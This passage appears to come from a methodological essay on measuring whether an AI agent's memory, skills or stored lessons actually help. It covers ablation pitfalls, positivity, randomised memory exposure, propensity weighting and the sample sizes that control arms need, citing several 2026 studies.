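The right content can matter a great deal when the agent can't get the information anywhere else. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to keep notes in files during tasks too long for its context, so that it could read them after its transcript was cleared. When they blanked the files at the first clearing, average success fell by 14.1 percentage points. When they instead replaced the files with notes from a different task, it fell by 11.5. The wrong notes were nearly as bad as blank ones, so the benefit must come from the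 content of the notes rather than from having a file to read.

These are working notes from a single run, not lessons from earlier runs, so the figures don't carry over to the owner's 40 lessons. Luo and colleagues had also trained the model to depend on its files. Removing something a system has learned to rely on can lower its performance more than never having had it would. They tested the effect of never having had it separately, for one part of the memory. A model trained from the start with only one short notes file reached 41.8% success, compared with 54.4% for the model that could create files freely.

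### Tasks gained and tasks lost

A net effect near zero can mean that the lessons did nothing, or that they helped with many tasks and broke about as many. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, counted gains and losses separately. They ran three coding agents on 486 office tasks (94 questions about US Treasury documents and 392 spreadsheet edits), once without skills and once with each of three skill libraries. Across the 18 comparisons, the agents with skills solved 553 tasks they had failed without them and failed 324 they had solved without them, so the losses cancelled 59% of the gains.

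Counting losses as well as gains can change which library looks best. On the Treasury questions with Claude Code, the three libraries gained 10, 11 and 12 tasks and lost 2, 4 and 7 respectively, so the library that gained the fewest tasks had the best net result. An owner might also care about losses separately from the net result, if users mind more when an agent fails at something it used to do.

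But Tank and Nama ran each condition only once, so some of these gains and losses are probably due to chance, as in Bob's test of eight scenarios. In one comparison, there were 45 gains and 41 losses on spreadsheet tasks, about what one would expect if the skills did nothing and 170 of the 392 tasks had a 50% chance of success on each run. The true number of tasks that the skills broke could be much smaller than 324. The net figure doesn't have this problem, because chance adds equally to both counts on average. Only three of the 18 net effects remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, all for Claude Code on spreadsheets, where the libraries added 11 or 12 percentage points.

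The study also found that control runs still receive part of the treatment if the control arm blocks skills from loading but leaves their descriptions in the prompt. Harnesses commonly keep a short description of every skill there and load the full text only when the agent asks for it. With one agent and library, success on spreadsheet tasks rose by 6.9 points, and the agent had never opened a skill in 52 of the 62 tasks gained. Tank and Nama conclude that descriptions alone can change an agent's behaviour. They recommend three arms: no library, descriptions only, and descriptions with the full skills available.

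Their evidence for this effect is weaker than their argument for the three arms. One example is a question about customs duties, which the agent answered correctly without skills. It gave the same wrong answer with each of the three libraries, although it opened no skills. Tank and Nama attribute the change to the words "revised" and "customs" in two descriptions. But they compared all three libraries with the same single run without skills. If the agent usually gets this question wrong and was right once by luck, the results would look the same. A few more runs without skills would distinguish the two explanations.

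### Why some studies find large effects and others none

Learned material can't help much if the model already knows what it contains. After finding no benefit on familiar tasks, Sha and colleagues wrote 260 small tasks that each depended on an invented rule, such as an unusual checksum, and put the rule only in a skill. None of the four models solved any of these tasks without the skill, but they solved between 72% and 100% with it. This result was nearly inevitable, since the skill supplied a rule that the task left out, but it does confirm that the models read and applied the skill.

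A similar test used 18 real skills from the library, each recording details of a published study that a model could not guess, such as doses and sample sizes. Success rose from zero to 69% when the experimenters supplied the right skill. It stayed at zero when the agent relied on the library's keyword search, which looked only at titles and returned generic programming advice even though the right skill was in the library. The library's estimated effect is therefore zero if the treatment includes the search and 69 percentage points if the experimenters supply the skill.

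A positive control supplies a skill that ought to work, which guards against reading too much into a null result. Huang did not include one and acknowledges this. Without any skill, the models passed 28 of the 56 data-science tasks more than 80% of the time and 11 less than 30% of the time, which left only 17 where a skill had much chance of showing an effect. Nobody knows whether an expert's skills would have raised the scores on those tasks. An earlier benchmark, SkillsBench, found a gain of 16.2 points from skills written by people and none from skills written by models, so who writes the skills may matter as well.

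Some memory never reaches the runs it is supposed to help. If the lessons affect only the runs that retrieve them, then

average effect over all runs = share of runs reached × average effect on those runs

Son, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, tested an agent that stores its reasoning on each question and looks it up when a similar question arrives. They ran eight sets of about 100 questions with the memory on and off. Accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher with it on (interval −1.1 to +4.6). In the six sets where they checked, 24% of the questions had a similar earlier question. Even if the memory had raised accuracy by 10 points on those questions, it would have raised overall accuracy by only 2.4 points.

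Son and colleagues also looked at the 138 questions the memory could reach because a similar question had come earlier. They found a change of −1.2 points on these, with an interval from −7.3 to +4.6, which is wide because there were so few questions. This avoids the bias in comparing only runs with a lookup, because whether a similar question came earlier doesn't depend on how well the agent is doing.

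Son and colleagues explain this by arguing that ordinary question-answering benchmarks can't test this sort of memory. The questions are independent, and each comes with its own evidence. The experimenters also have to empty the store between conditions, or the agent may find its own earlier answers. The agent can then draw only on its reasoning about unrelated questions. Son and colleagues therefore infer that a reported memory gain on such a benchmark is more likely to be an error than a real effect. That inference is fair for trivia questions but would go too far for benchmarks whose tasks share an environment. In AppWorld, for example, a lesson about how one app behaves can help with tasks the agent has never seen.

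### Lessons that duplicate each other

Even with the right kind of control, the measured effect of a lesson depends on which other lessons are present. Suppose that two of the owner's lessons give the same advice in different words. Lesson A tells the agent to run the tests before committing code, and lesson B tells it to check that everything passes before it finishes. Either one is enough to make the agent run the tests, and the success rates are:

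| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 60% | 68% |
| With A | 68% | 68% |

Each lesson adds 8 points when the other is absent and nothing when the other is present. Statisticians call this an interaction, and measure it as the difference between those two effects:

interaction = (with both − with B only) − (with A only − with neither) = (68 − 68) − (68 − 60) = −8

The answer the owner gets for each lesson depends on how the controls are chosen:

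| Method | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one lesson to an agent that has neither | +8 | +8 | not measured |
| Remove one lesson from an agent that has both | 0 | 0 | not measured |
| Remove both | not measured | not measured | +8 |
| Withhold each at random from half the runs | +4 | +4 | +8 |
| Withhold each at random from 10% of runs | +0.8 | +0.8 | +8 |

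Ablation usually removes one lesson at a time, which gives the most dangerous result here. Each lesson appears useless when removed alone, so an owner may delete both and lose 8 points. The owner can avoid this by deleting one lesson and measuring the other again before deleting it. Removing all lessons at once gives the right value for the pair but doesn't show which lessons to keep.

Random withholding produces all four combinations of lessons A and B in the same batch of runs. The measured effect of lesson A is the average of 8 points (when B is missing) and 0 (when B is present), weighted by how often each happens. At a control rate of 50% for each lesson, the average is 4. At 10%, B is present in nine runs out of ten, and the average is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 points. A small standing control arm therefore gives nearly the same misleading answer as removing one lesson at a time. The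 pair's effect can still be measured from the runs that lack both lessons, but a week of 1,000 runs would include only about ten of them, compared with 250 at a rate of 50%.

Lessons can also depend on each other. If lesson A names a diagnostic tool and lesson B explains how to read its output, each may be worthless alone while the pair adds 8 points. Removing either one then lowers the score by 8 points, and an owner who added up the two effects would credit the pair with 16.

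Measured interactions range from negligible to large. Huang's skills had optional sections of worked examples and reference notes, and the study ran all four combinations. The notes changed the pass rate by −0.2 points without the examples and by −1.0 with them. The interaction is therefore −0.8 points, well within chance variation. In the averages from Wang and colleagues, the interaction between lessons and transcripts is about −12 points, larger than the effect of the lessons alone.

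Forty lessons have more than a trillion possible combinations, which is too many to test. But they form only 780 pairs, and if the harness withholds each lesson from a random half of the runs, each of a pair's four combinations occurs in about a quarter of the runs. Most live work can't be done with so many lessons missing, which is a reason to use practice tasks, as Pham and colleagues did with their eight blocks. The measured effects are also averages over collections of about 20 lessons that nobody plans to use. The owner still has to test the chosen collection as a whole, because its effect may differ from the sum of its lessons' measured effects.

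### Four conditions for a valid memory ablation

Before Son and colleagues found their small, uncertain effect, they had several results that seemed to show memory helping. They traced these results to mistakes in their own experiments and used what they learned to set four conditions that a memory ablation should meet.

The component being tested must actually run. In all of Son and colleagues' earlier ablations, the system wrote its reasoning to the store but nothing ever read it, so the arm "with memory" had none. Another component, which was supposed to reorder search results, failed on every call and silently kept the existing order. Software often falls back like this so that one fault doesn't stop the whole system, but this hides the fault. Son and colleagues recommend printing a counter for each component in every experiment's summary and checking that it is above zero. They also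 send a test query through each arm, which must trigger a lookup when memory is on and must not when memory is off. Testing only the arm with memory off isn't enough, since a broken memory would pass.

Runs must also be independent. When the experimenters repeated a set of questions, the agent searched its store for similar past questions and found the same ones, along with its own previous answers. In one run, all 100 questions already had stored reasoning. On one dataset, the score rose with every repetition in all six groups of repeated runs, which would happen by chance about six times in 10,000. Emptying the store before the run lowered a score on that kind of question from 29.5% to 22.8%. Experimenters can detect the problem by searching the store for the test questions before starting. The same problem occurs in a live agent when runs with a lesson leave notes that the control runs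 can read.

The third condition is that the two arms differ in only one thing. On a set of multiple-choice questions, memory appeared to raise accuracy by 37 percentage points, but the program that extracts the chosen letter from the model's reply had been fixed in only one arm. With the same program in both, the gain was 1 point. The original switch for turning memory off had also moved the agent to a different process and changed where it got its evidence. Son and colleagues suggest comparing the requests the two arms send, which should differ in exactly one field.

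Such a comparison would not reveal a difference in timing. In another question set, a server outage during the arm without memory made 17 questions fail, while one failed in the arm with memory. Memory seemed to add 7.1 points when failures were counted as wrong answers, but the difference was −0.6 when the failed questions were left out. Son and colleagues had excluded this set from their average because its questions overlapped with other sets. Had they included it, the outage would have made the overall benefit of memory appear statistically significant.

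Finally, the effect must be larger than the variation between identical runs. Repeated runs of the same configuration varied by 9 or 10 points in either direction, more than any difference the team had planned to report. The team had been estimating uncertainty by resampling the questions within one run, which misses differences between runs and made the uncertainty look half as large as it was. Much of the variation came from the leftover answers in the store, and emptying it before every run reduced the variation to about 1 point in either direction. An owner should therefore measure this variation on the system as it now runs, and again after any repair.

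These conditions come from one team's work on one system, and there may be others. Son and colleagues argue that a remaining bias is unlikely because their corrections moved scores both up and down. This is some evidence that they weren't steering towards a preferred result, but an undiscovered fault could still push scores in one direction. They acknowledge one remaining problem, which is that the arm with memory ran first in all eight pairs and had 7 failed questions, while the arm without memory had 23. Leaving out the failed questions reduces the estimated benefit of memory from 1.5 points to 0.3. They can't say whether the memory setting, the order or the time of day caused the extra failures. Choosing the arm at random at the start of each run would have removed the last two explanations.

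## Every change must sometimes be present and sometimes absent

Choosing the arm at random helps only if the draw can come out either way. If the harness always supplies a lesson, there are no control runs, and if it never does, there are no treated runs. This is the positivity condition, which Bob's lesson on verifying external actions failed to meet. For every kind of run that the estimate is meant to cover,

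0 < *P*(change present | kind of run) < 1

The probability in the middle is the propensity. *Regression and Causality* (2020) explains that randomised studies typically keep it strictly between 0 and 1 by design. Ordinary operation often does not, because many harnesses pick lessons by a fixed rule.

Suppose the owner's harness supplies a lesson in every repair and in a random half of the runs that build something new, and 44% of the repairs succeed. The success rate for repairs without the lesson might be 40%, which would mean the lesson helps, or 50%, which would mean it harms. The log would look the same in either case, and more repairs would only make the 44% more precise. The owner could assume that the lesson affects repairs in the same way as new work, but the estimate for repairs would then depend on that assumption. It is safer to limit the claim to new work, and *Regression and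 Causality* also suggests changing the question or the target population when the requirement that a change be sometimes present and sometimes absent is severely violated.

Control runs can also be missing by chance. If the harness leaves the lesson out of 10% of runs, and a rare kind of task comes up 20 times a week, about one week in eight will have no control run of that kind (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). More weeks of data will fix this. *A Practical Introduction to Bayesian Estimation of Causal Effects* (2020) calls this a random violation of positivity, as opposed to a structural one, where a rule makes one arm impossible. The data may look the same in both cases. *Positivity* (2022) illustrates this with a table whose empty cells fit either explanation, so telling them apart requires knowing how runs were assigned. Saving the propensity with each run provides that information, since a recorded 0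 or 1 means the violation is structural and more weeks won't help.

### Useless or never tested

An owner can easily spot a lesson that is almost always present, like the three of Bob's that matched more than 80% of sessions. A memory that never reaches the prompt is harder to spot because its estimated effect looks like an ordinary result.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, studied this problem in agents that answer questions about long conversations. Each turn of the conversation is one memory. A retriever, which is a search program, ranks the memories by their similarity to the question, and the top six go into the prompt. The store can influence the answer only through the prompt, so the usefulness of a single memory is a product, like the average effect of a memory system that reaches only some runs:

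usefulness for a question = chance that the retriever returns the memory × effect on the answer once it is in the prompt

The effect in the second factor compares two prompts with the same number of memories, one with the memory in question and one with the next-ranked memory in its place.

When a memory has no chance of being retrieved, its effect is zero, whatever its value would be in the prompt. Behnam and Wang prove that adding the memory to the store in some runs and removing it in others cannot recover this value, because the model reads the same prompt either way. The difference between the two arms is therefore zero whether the memory is useless or has just never been tested.

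Behnam and Wang give the example of a question about which streaming service a user had started using most recently. The answer was Disney+, and a needed memory mentioned a free trial of Disney+ the month before. That memory ranked 23rd of 458, too low for a prompt with six slots. They first tried store-level randomisation, which drops memories from the store at random before the search. The model received exactly the same text in all 90 runs, and the estimated effect was 0.000 with a standard error of 0.000. An owner could easily mistake this for a precise finding that the memory does nothing, when the runs gave no information about its effect. When they instead put the memory into the prompt in six runs, the estimate was +0.704 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.329. This figure is only rough because there were so few runs.

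Dropping other memories would move this one up into the prompt only if at least 17 of the 22 ranked above it were dropped at once. If each is dropped with probability 10%, the chance of this is below one in 100 million.

The zero is correct as long as the retriever and the questions stay the same, because deleting a memory that never reaches the prompt changes no answers. But the memory may still contain useful information, so an owner who deletes it because of the zero could lose something that a better retriever or different questions would have brought into the prompt.

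### Reserving slots for random memories

Behnam and Wang's remedy is to randomise some of the memories that enter the prompt. The retriever fills *B* − *k* of the *B* memory slots as usual, and the harness fills the other *k* with memories drawn at random from a chosen pool. In their main experiment, *B* was 6, *k* was 2 and the pool held about 32 memories.

Giving each memory an independent chance at the reserved slots at every step would be simplest, but about a third of the 32 memories would get fewer than five exposures, the minimum that Behnam and Wang accept for an estimate. The 180 reserved slots over 90 steps average about 5.6 per memory, but independent draws distribute them unevenly.

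They use balanced assignment instead, which gives every memory exactly five or six exposures and leaves only the timing to chance. In effect, the harness writes each memory's name on five or six cards, 180 in all, then shuffles them and deals two for each of the 90 steps. If both cards in a step name the same memory, the harness swaps one with a card from a later step. A memory with six exposures has a known propensity of 6/90, or about 7%.

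The number of steps this requires depends on the size of the pool:

steps needed = minimum exposures per memory × memories in the pool ÷ reserved slots

Showing each of 32 memories at least five times, with two slots per step, takes 80 steps. An average LongMemEval store has 487 memories, so testing all of them would take about 1,218 steps. The 90 steps were also 90 attempts at the same question with the same store, which is possible in a benchmark but rarely in live work.

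### Weighting runs by their propensity

When the propensity is the same in every run, the owner can subtract the control arm's average from the treatment arm's. But the propensity often differs between runs. The owner's harness might supply a lesson in 80% of repairs and 50% of new work, perhaps because the lesson seems more relevant to repairs. Repairs then make up a larger share of the treatment arm than of the control arm, so the difference between the averages is again confounded by the type of task.

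Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by weighting each run by one divided by the probability of the assignment it received. Each repair had a one-in-five chance of going without the lesson, so a repair in the control arm counts five times, once for itself and four times for similar repairs that received the lesson.

To see why this works, write *e* for a run's propensity and *Y*(with) for its outcome if it gets the lesson. With probability *e* the run gets the lesson and contributes *Y*(with)/*e* to the total. Otherwise it contributes nothing. Its average contribution is

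*e* × *Y*(with)/*e* + (1 − *e*) × 0 = *Y*(with)

The propensity cancels, so the average over all runs estimates what the average outcome would have been if every run had had the lesson. The same argument with 1 − *e* in place of *e* gives the average without the lesson. The method fails if *e* is 0 or 1, because one of the two calculations would divide by zero.

Here are five invented runs:

| Run | Kind | Propensity *e* | Lesson | Success | Weight |
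|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repair | 0.8 | yes | 1 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 |
| 2 | repair | 0.8 | yes | 0 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 |
| 3 | repair | 0.8 | no | 0 | 1/0.2 = 5 |
| 4 | new work | 0.5 | yes | 1 | 1/0.5 = 2 |
| 5 | new work | 0.5 | no | 1 | 1/0.5 = 2 |

With the lesson, the weighted successes add up to 1.25 + 2 = 3.25. Dividing by the five runs gives 65%. Without the lesson, they add up to 2, which gives 40%. The estimated effect is 25 points, compared with 17 from the unweighted success rates of 67% and 50%.

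Five runs are far too few for a real estimate, and the method can also give success rates above 100%. If run 3 had succeeded, the weighted successes without the lesson would have totalled 7, and the estimated success rate would have been 7/5 = 140%. The self-normalised form prevents this by dividing by the sum of the weights in each arm instead of the number of runs. Each sum equals the number of runs on average, but here the sums are 4.5 and 7. The self-normalised rates are 3.25/4.5 = 72% with the lesson and 2/7 = 29% without it, and the second would have been 100% if run 3 had succeeded. This form generally has a slight bias, which shrinks as runs accumulate, but its estimates are usually steadier.

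In Behnam and Wang's design, each memory has the same propensity at every step, so the weights cancel in the self-normalised form. For a memory with six exposures, the estimate is the average score of those six runs minus the average score of the other 84.

Both forms work poorly when propensities are close to 0 or 1. *Posterior Predictive Treatment Assignment Methods for Causal Inference* (2019) warns that a few observations can then carry enough weight to dominate the sample. *A framework for causal inference* (2020) therefore requires propensities to be bounded away from 0 and 1. At a propensity of 0.99, a single control run counts as 100 runs, which is one reason the error grows as the control rate falls. Analysts often cap the weights to limit the influence of any single run, but capping adds some bias and cannot make up for runs that never happened.

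### What random exposure found

LongMemEval tests recall over conversations of nearly 500 turns. For the 30 questions in Behnam and Wang's main analysis, the benchmark's annotations mark 113 memories as evidence for the answers, and these are counted as needed. With store-level randomisation, 61 of the 113 (54%) never reached the prompt, so the experiment could not identify their effect. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long dialogues with many questions each, the needed memory never reached the prompt in 67% of 359 pairs of a question and a needed memory. Of the other 52 needed memories on LongMemEval, 37 reached the prompt in more than 80% of runs, and only nine in between 10% and 80%.

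Returning more search results would not have solved the problem. Behnam and Wang also replayed the LongMemEval conversations through Mem0, a memory system already in use, whose stores averaged 291 memories. The needed memories that Mem0 never returned had a median rank of 139. Including half of them would have required putting 138 memories into the prompt.

Behnam and Wang compared the two designs by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen needed memory gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. With the same number of runs, the AUC was 0.54 for store-level randomisation and 0.66 for random exposure. The two designs performed almost equally, at 0.655 and 0.658, on memories that the retriever returned at least 80% of the time. The improvement therefore came from memories that the store-level experiment had never tested.

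An AUC of 0.66 is still modest, but even a perfect estimate of usefulness would not reach 1, because a needed memory can do harm on its own. For example, the correct answer to a question about a user's total hours of gaming was 140. A memory of 10 hours spent on one game lowered the score by 0.256, because the model tended to report 10 hours as the total.

The bigger reservation is that Behnam and Wang built the pool knowing which memories were needed, which an owner doesn't know in advance. The pool held those memories, the 20 highest-ranked others and 10 more chosen at random. The experiment shows that random exposure can measure memories in the pool, but the three practical rules they tried for choosing a pool found almost none of the needed memories. When they used the whole store as the pool, 64% of the memories got no random exposures and none got five.

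Random exposure also takes slots from memories the retriever would have chosen. The average answer score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 0.223 to 0.197, a drop that chance could easily explain (p = 0.45). Scores rose on 14 of the 30 questions and fell on 10. Two questions for which the retriever had already found the right evidence drove the average down.

### From measuring memories to deleting them

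Deleting a memory is permanent, while an owner who keeps it can reconsider later. Behnam and Wang therefore derive a rule that deletes a memory only if its estimated effect is clearly negative. How negative depends on how many future questions the memory could still affect, compared with the number before the next review. If the ratio is ten, the estimate must be at least 0.9 standard errors below zero. They allowed up to ten deletions for each of the 30 LongMemEval questions:

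| What they randomised | Which memories they deleted | Deleted | Needed memories among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| the store | ten per question | 300 | 35 |
| the store | only clearly negative ones | 138 | 15 |
| two prompt slots | ten per question | 300 | 27 |
| two prompt slots | only clearly negative ones | 116 | 6 |
| two prompt slots, plus forced removals | only clearly negative ones | 151 | 10 |

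The forced removals in the last row deal with the opposite failure of positivity, in which a memory is always present. One memory, about newborn twins, ranked third of 494 for its question. The retriever still filled four slots, so this memory was in the prompt in all 90 runs and had no control runs. Behnam and Wang formally assume only that the chance of retrieval is above zero, but they acknowledge when discussing this memory that both arms are necessary. Forty memories had this problem, and forcing them out of the prompt in some runs gave each one a control arm.

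But forced removals raised the AUC by only 0.007, and the number of wrongly deleted memories rose from six to ten. The simpler design could not produce estimates for three of the four additional memories, and the rule never deletes a memory that has no estimate. Forced removals produced estimates for these three, but with too much error, so the rule deleted them. An owner who extends random exposure to more memories should therefore expect some of them to be wrongly deleted, unless the estimates are precise enough or deleted memories can be restored.

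A simple count of accesses was better than either kind of estimate at sparing needed memories. When Behnam and Wang listed the 30 least-accessed memories in each store as candidates for deletion, needed ones appeared at no more than 0.11 times the rate expected by chance. The figure was 0.68 for lists based on estimates from random exposure and 0.97 for lists based on estimates from store-level randomisation. Needed memories were accessed on average 1.9 times as often as typical ones, so the count protected them, but it would equally protect a harmful lesson that the agent uses often.

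Even an accurate estimate may not apply to the next question. On LoCoMo, Behnam and Wang estimated each memory's usefulness on half of the questions about a conversation and compared the estimate with the memory's actual contribution on the other half. No method they tried for combining the estimates gave a correlation above about 0.1. The benchmark's own evidence labels reached 0.286 on the same data, so a stronger correlation was possible.

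Of the 109 needed memories in this analysis, 77 were evidence for exactly one of about 30 questions. If such a memory adds 30 points to that question and nothing to the others, it adds 1 point on average, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Judging each memory by its highest estimate for any question avoids this dilution, but it keeps nearly every memory, because nearly all of them help with at least one question. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another collection, where 72% of the memories relevant to at least one task are relevant to only one.

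These are mostly facts from conversations. A lesson such as "run the tests before committing code" applies to many runs, so its past effect is probably a better guide to its future effect, but Behnam and Wang did not test such lessons.

### Memories that always appear together

If two memories always appear in the same runs, comparing runs with and without them can't separate their effects. Simsek (2026) simulated this in *When to Forget* using Memory Worth, the share of successes among the runs that retrieved a memory. One memory had a true usefulness of 0.90 and the other 0.05. When they always appeared together, both scored about 0.49 after 10,000 runs.

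Separating the two memories in 10% of those runs barely helped, with scores of 0.496 and 0.490, and a clear gap appeared only at about 30%. This is partly because the score averages all the runs with a memory and leaves out the runs without it. The useful memory's 0.496 combines the 90% of its runs that included both memories, which succeeded 49% of the time, with the 10% where it appeared alone, which must have succeeded about 55% of the time. Comparing these two groups directly would show a difference of 6 percentage points, instead of the 0.6-point difference between the memories' scores.

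At the other extreme, where the useful memory always appeared alone, Simsek reported a score of 0.000 for the hitchhiker and called the resulting order correct. But by Simsek's description of the set-up, the hitchhiker then appeared in no runs. The definition of Memory Worth gives a memory with no trials a score of 0.5, so the zero seems to be another case of an untested memory looking worthless.

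When every run retrieves the same number of memories, we also can't use the results to tell whether any memory is better than an empty prompt, only whether one memory is worth more than another (Behnam 2026, *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*). Suppose every run retrieves exactly two of four memories. Adding 5 points to the value of each memory and subtracting 10 points from the success rate with no memories would leave every run's predicted result unchanged. Behnam checked 14 standard memory benchmarks in 55 configurations, and none determined the value of even one memory compared with an empty prompt. Behnam and Wang's estimates don't have this problem, because they compare a memory with whatever else would have filled its slot. In a pool of mostly irrelevant memories, that is close to a placebo control.

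Varying the number of memories retrieved is not enough to measure each one's value if the retriever always takes them from the top of the same ranking, because the larger sets then contain the smaller ones. On HotpotQA questions with a shared store, when the harness filled three, five or eight slots this way, Behnam's log contained enough information to determine the value of only 0.1% of memories. The share rose to 79.7% when the harness also gave some slots to the relevant memories it had retrieved least often. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on HotpotQA and rose by 2.7 on LoCoMo, where the ordinary retriever had been missing most of the evidence.

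The owner of the 40 lessons can get the same variety by making a separate random draw for each matching lesson. At a control rate of 10%, if two lessons always match together, exactly one of them will be in the prompt in 18% of the runs where they match. The number of lessons in the prompt will also vary.

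## How many control runs are needed

In the running example, the estimate of the 4-point effect has a standard error of about 5 percentage points after one week at a 10% control rate. The 95% interval extends about 10 points on either side of the estimate, so the owner can't yet tell whether the lesson helps or harms.

### Precision and the control rate

The standard error depends on the number of runs *n*, the control rate *p* and the variance *s*² of a single outcome. When runs either succeed or fail, *s*² = *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the success rate. For example, *s*² is 0.25 when *r* is 50% and 0.24 when *r* is 60%.

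The average of *m* independent runs has variance *s*²/*m*. The control arm has *np* runs and the treatment arm has *n*(1 − *p*), and the variance of the difference between their averages is the sum of the two variances:

variance of the estimated effect = *s*²/(*np*) + *s*²/(*n*(1 − *p*)) = *s*²/(*np*(1 − *p*))

The standard error is the square root of this. For a given number of runs, it is smallest when the two arms are the same size, which is the usual advice for this reason, as Feit and Berman note in *Test & Roll* (2018). A control rate of *p* has an efficiency of 4*p*(1 − *p*) relative to an even split. At 10% this is 0.36, so 1,000 runs give the same precision as 360 runs split evenly. At 1%, they give the same precision as about 40.

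A conventional test counts an effect as real if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when the change does nothing. To have an 80% chance of passing this threshold (80% power), the true effect *d* must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Squaring 2.8 and solving for *n* gives

runs needed = 7.85 × *s*²/(*d*² × *p*(1 − *p*))

For a lesson that raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, with *s*² taken at the midpoint, the formula gives these numbers:

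| Control rate | Efficiency | Runs needed | Control runs among them | Weeks at 1,000 runs a week | Weeks for a rise from 50% to 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 780 | 390 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 64% | 1,210 | 240 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| 10% | 36% | 2,160 | 220 | 2.2 | 8.7 |
| 5% | 19% | 4,090 | 200 | 4.1 | 16.5 |
| 1% | 4% | 19,600 | 200 | 19.6 | 79 |

When control runs make up less than about 10% of all runs, lowering their share hardly changes the number needed. An owner who cuts the share from 10% to 1% still needs about 200 control runs and waits nine times as long to collect them.

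Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, because the formula divides by *d*². Detecting the lesson's 4-point effect in the running example would take about 12,800 runs at a 10% control rate, or 13 weeks.

These waiting times assume that the lesson is relevant to every run. If its keywords match only 5% of runs, the owner gets 50 useful runs a week, and detecting a ten-point effect with 10% of them as controls takes 43 weeks. An even split makes more sense for such a lesson because it takes 16 weeks and affects few runs.

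The formula also assumes a separate random draw for each run. Romitelli suggests assigning each user to a single arm, so that a skilled user's sessions don't appear in both. This makes the sessions within an arm less independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives standard errors for data clustered this way. If each user makes *m* runs and the outcomes of one user's runs have correlation *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 20 runs per user and a correlation of 0.1, the owner would need 2.9 times as many runs.

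Published tests of agent memory are often far smaller than the table requires. In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had an agent play the card game Slay the Spire 2 ten times in each of five conditions. It won three games with a bare prompt and six with a fuller prompt and a library of strategic skills. The win rate doubled, but the p-value is about 0.37, and Cheng and colleagues call the result directional rather than decisive. Detecting a rise from 30% to 60% with 80% power would take about 43 games per arm, at about 80 minutes per game. Ten games per condition is normal in this field, where Cheng and colleagues found that studies typically use 3 to 25.

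With even fewer runs, a comparison may be little better than a guess. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) tested pairings of coding agents with language models. When it compared two pairings with the same model by their three-run averages, the weaker one came out ahead in 28 to 44% of possible draws. Detecting the widest gap between any two pairings would have taken about 20 runs of each. The widest gap between two agents on the same model was a little over half as large and would have taken about 66 runs of each to detect.

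### Five outcomes per arm

In August 2026, Romitelli described how his platform, Zero Context Loss, tests changes to the documents it gives his agents. In each experiment, the platform randomly splits sessions equally between two arms before the agent sees any documents. Each experiment also has a declared minimum of 20 outcomes. While writing about this safeguard, Romitelli discovered that no code used the number. The check that ran required only five outcomes per arm.

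With five sessions in each arm, the platform's test finds a significant difference only if all five sessions in one arm succeed and all five in the other fail. If a document raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, the chance of this result in its favour is 0.6⁵ × 0.5⁵, or about 1 in 410. If the document leaves the rate at 50%, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. The platform would therefore almost never recommend a document this helpful, and a recommendation would be weak evidence that the document helped.

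The platform analyses each experiment once, as soon as it reaches the minimum, and then closes it permanently. Analysing it only once avoids inflating the false positive rate, which according to Romitelli can rise from 5% to 20 or 30% when people keep checking an accumulating result. But when the only analysis comes after five outcomes per arm, nearly every useful change gets an inconclusive verdict and no second test. The platform also stores the estimated effect without an interval, so a later reader can't tell whether it came from five sessions per arm or five hundred.

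Enforcing the declared minimum would not have solved the problem, since Romitelli estimates that with 20 outcomes per arm the test can detect only differences of around 30 percentage points. He also estimates how many sessions are needed to detect smaller effects, but his numbers are half the standard figures. The standard figures are about 388 sessions per arm for a rise from 50% to 60% and 1,565 for a rise from 50% to 55%.

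Romitelli thinks the minimum is five because a low threshold gives quick verdicts. The shortage of data is worst for small organisations. When an organisation has fewer than ten recorded sessions for a kind of task, the platform raises the probability of experimenting to its maximum of 40%. These organisations therefore use the largest share of their sessions for experiments and take the longest to collect enough outcomes for a useful answer.

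### What control runs cost

Control runs miss the benefit of a lesson, so an owner who expects the lesson to help is tempted to lower the control rate. If the lesson adds ten points to the success rate, a 10% control rate means ten fewer successes a week, and a 1% rate means one fewer.

But the owner needs about 200 control runs in either case, so cutting the rate mostly spreads the same cost over more weeks. If the lesson turns out to do harm, a smaller control arm also exposes more runs to it for longer. The next table gives the expected losses up to the time when the test reaches the sample size in the previous table:

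| Control rate | Weeks of testing | Successes forgone if the lesson adds 10 points | Successes lost if it takes away 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 39 | 39 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 24 | 97 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 22 | 194 |
| 5% | 4.1 | 20 | 389 |
| 1% | 19.6 | 20 | 1,940 |

Cutting the control rate from 10% to 1% gains about two successes if the lesson helps and loses about 1,750 if it harms. If these were the only two possibilities, the lower rate would yield more successes on average only when the chance of harm was below about 1 in 900. An even split would yield more than a 10% control rate whenever the chance of harm was above 10%.

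Few owners could justify putting the chance of harm as low as 1 in 900. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), language models wrote their own harnesses for a set of puzzle games and revised them twice. On games held back for testing, 3 of the 27 final versions scored more than five points worse than the originals. Some of those losses may be due to chance, but a repeat of one large loss also showed a decline.

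Lowering the control rate makes more sense once the test has shown that a lesson helps. Keeping 10% of runs in the control arm would then mean ten fewer successes a week, or about 520 a year. At 1%, the loss would be about 52 a year, but if a model update later turned the ten-point gain into a ten-point loss, the owner might need another 20 weeks to notice. Changing the rate can also bias the estimate if the owner pools runs from before and after the change.

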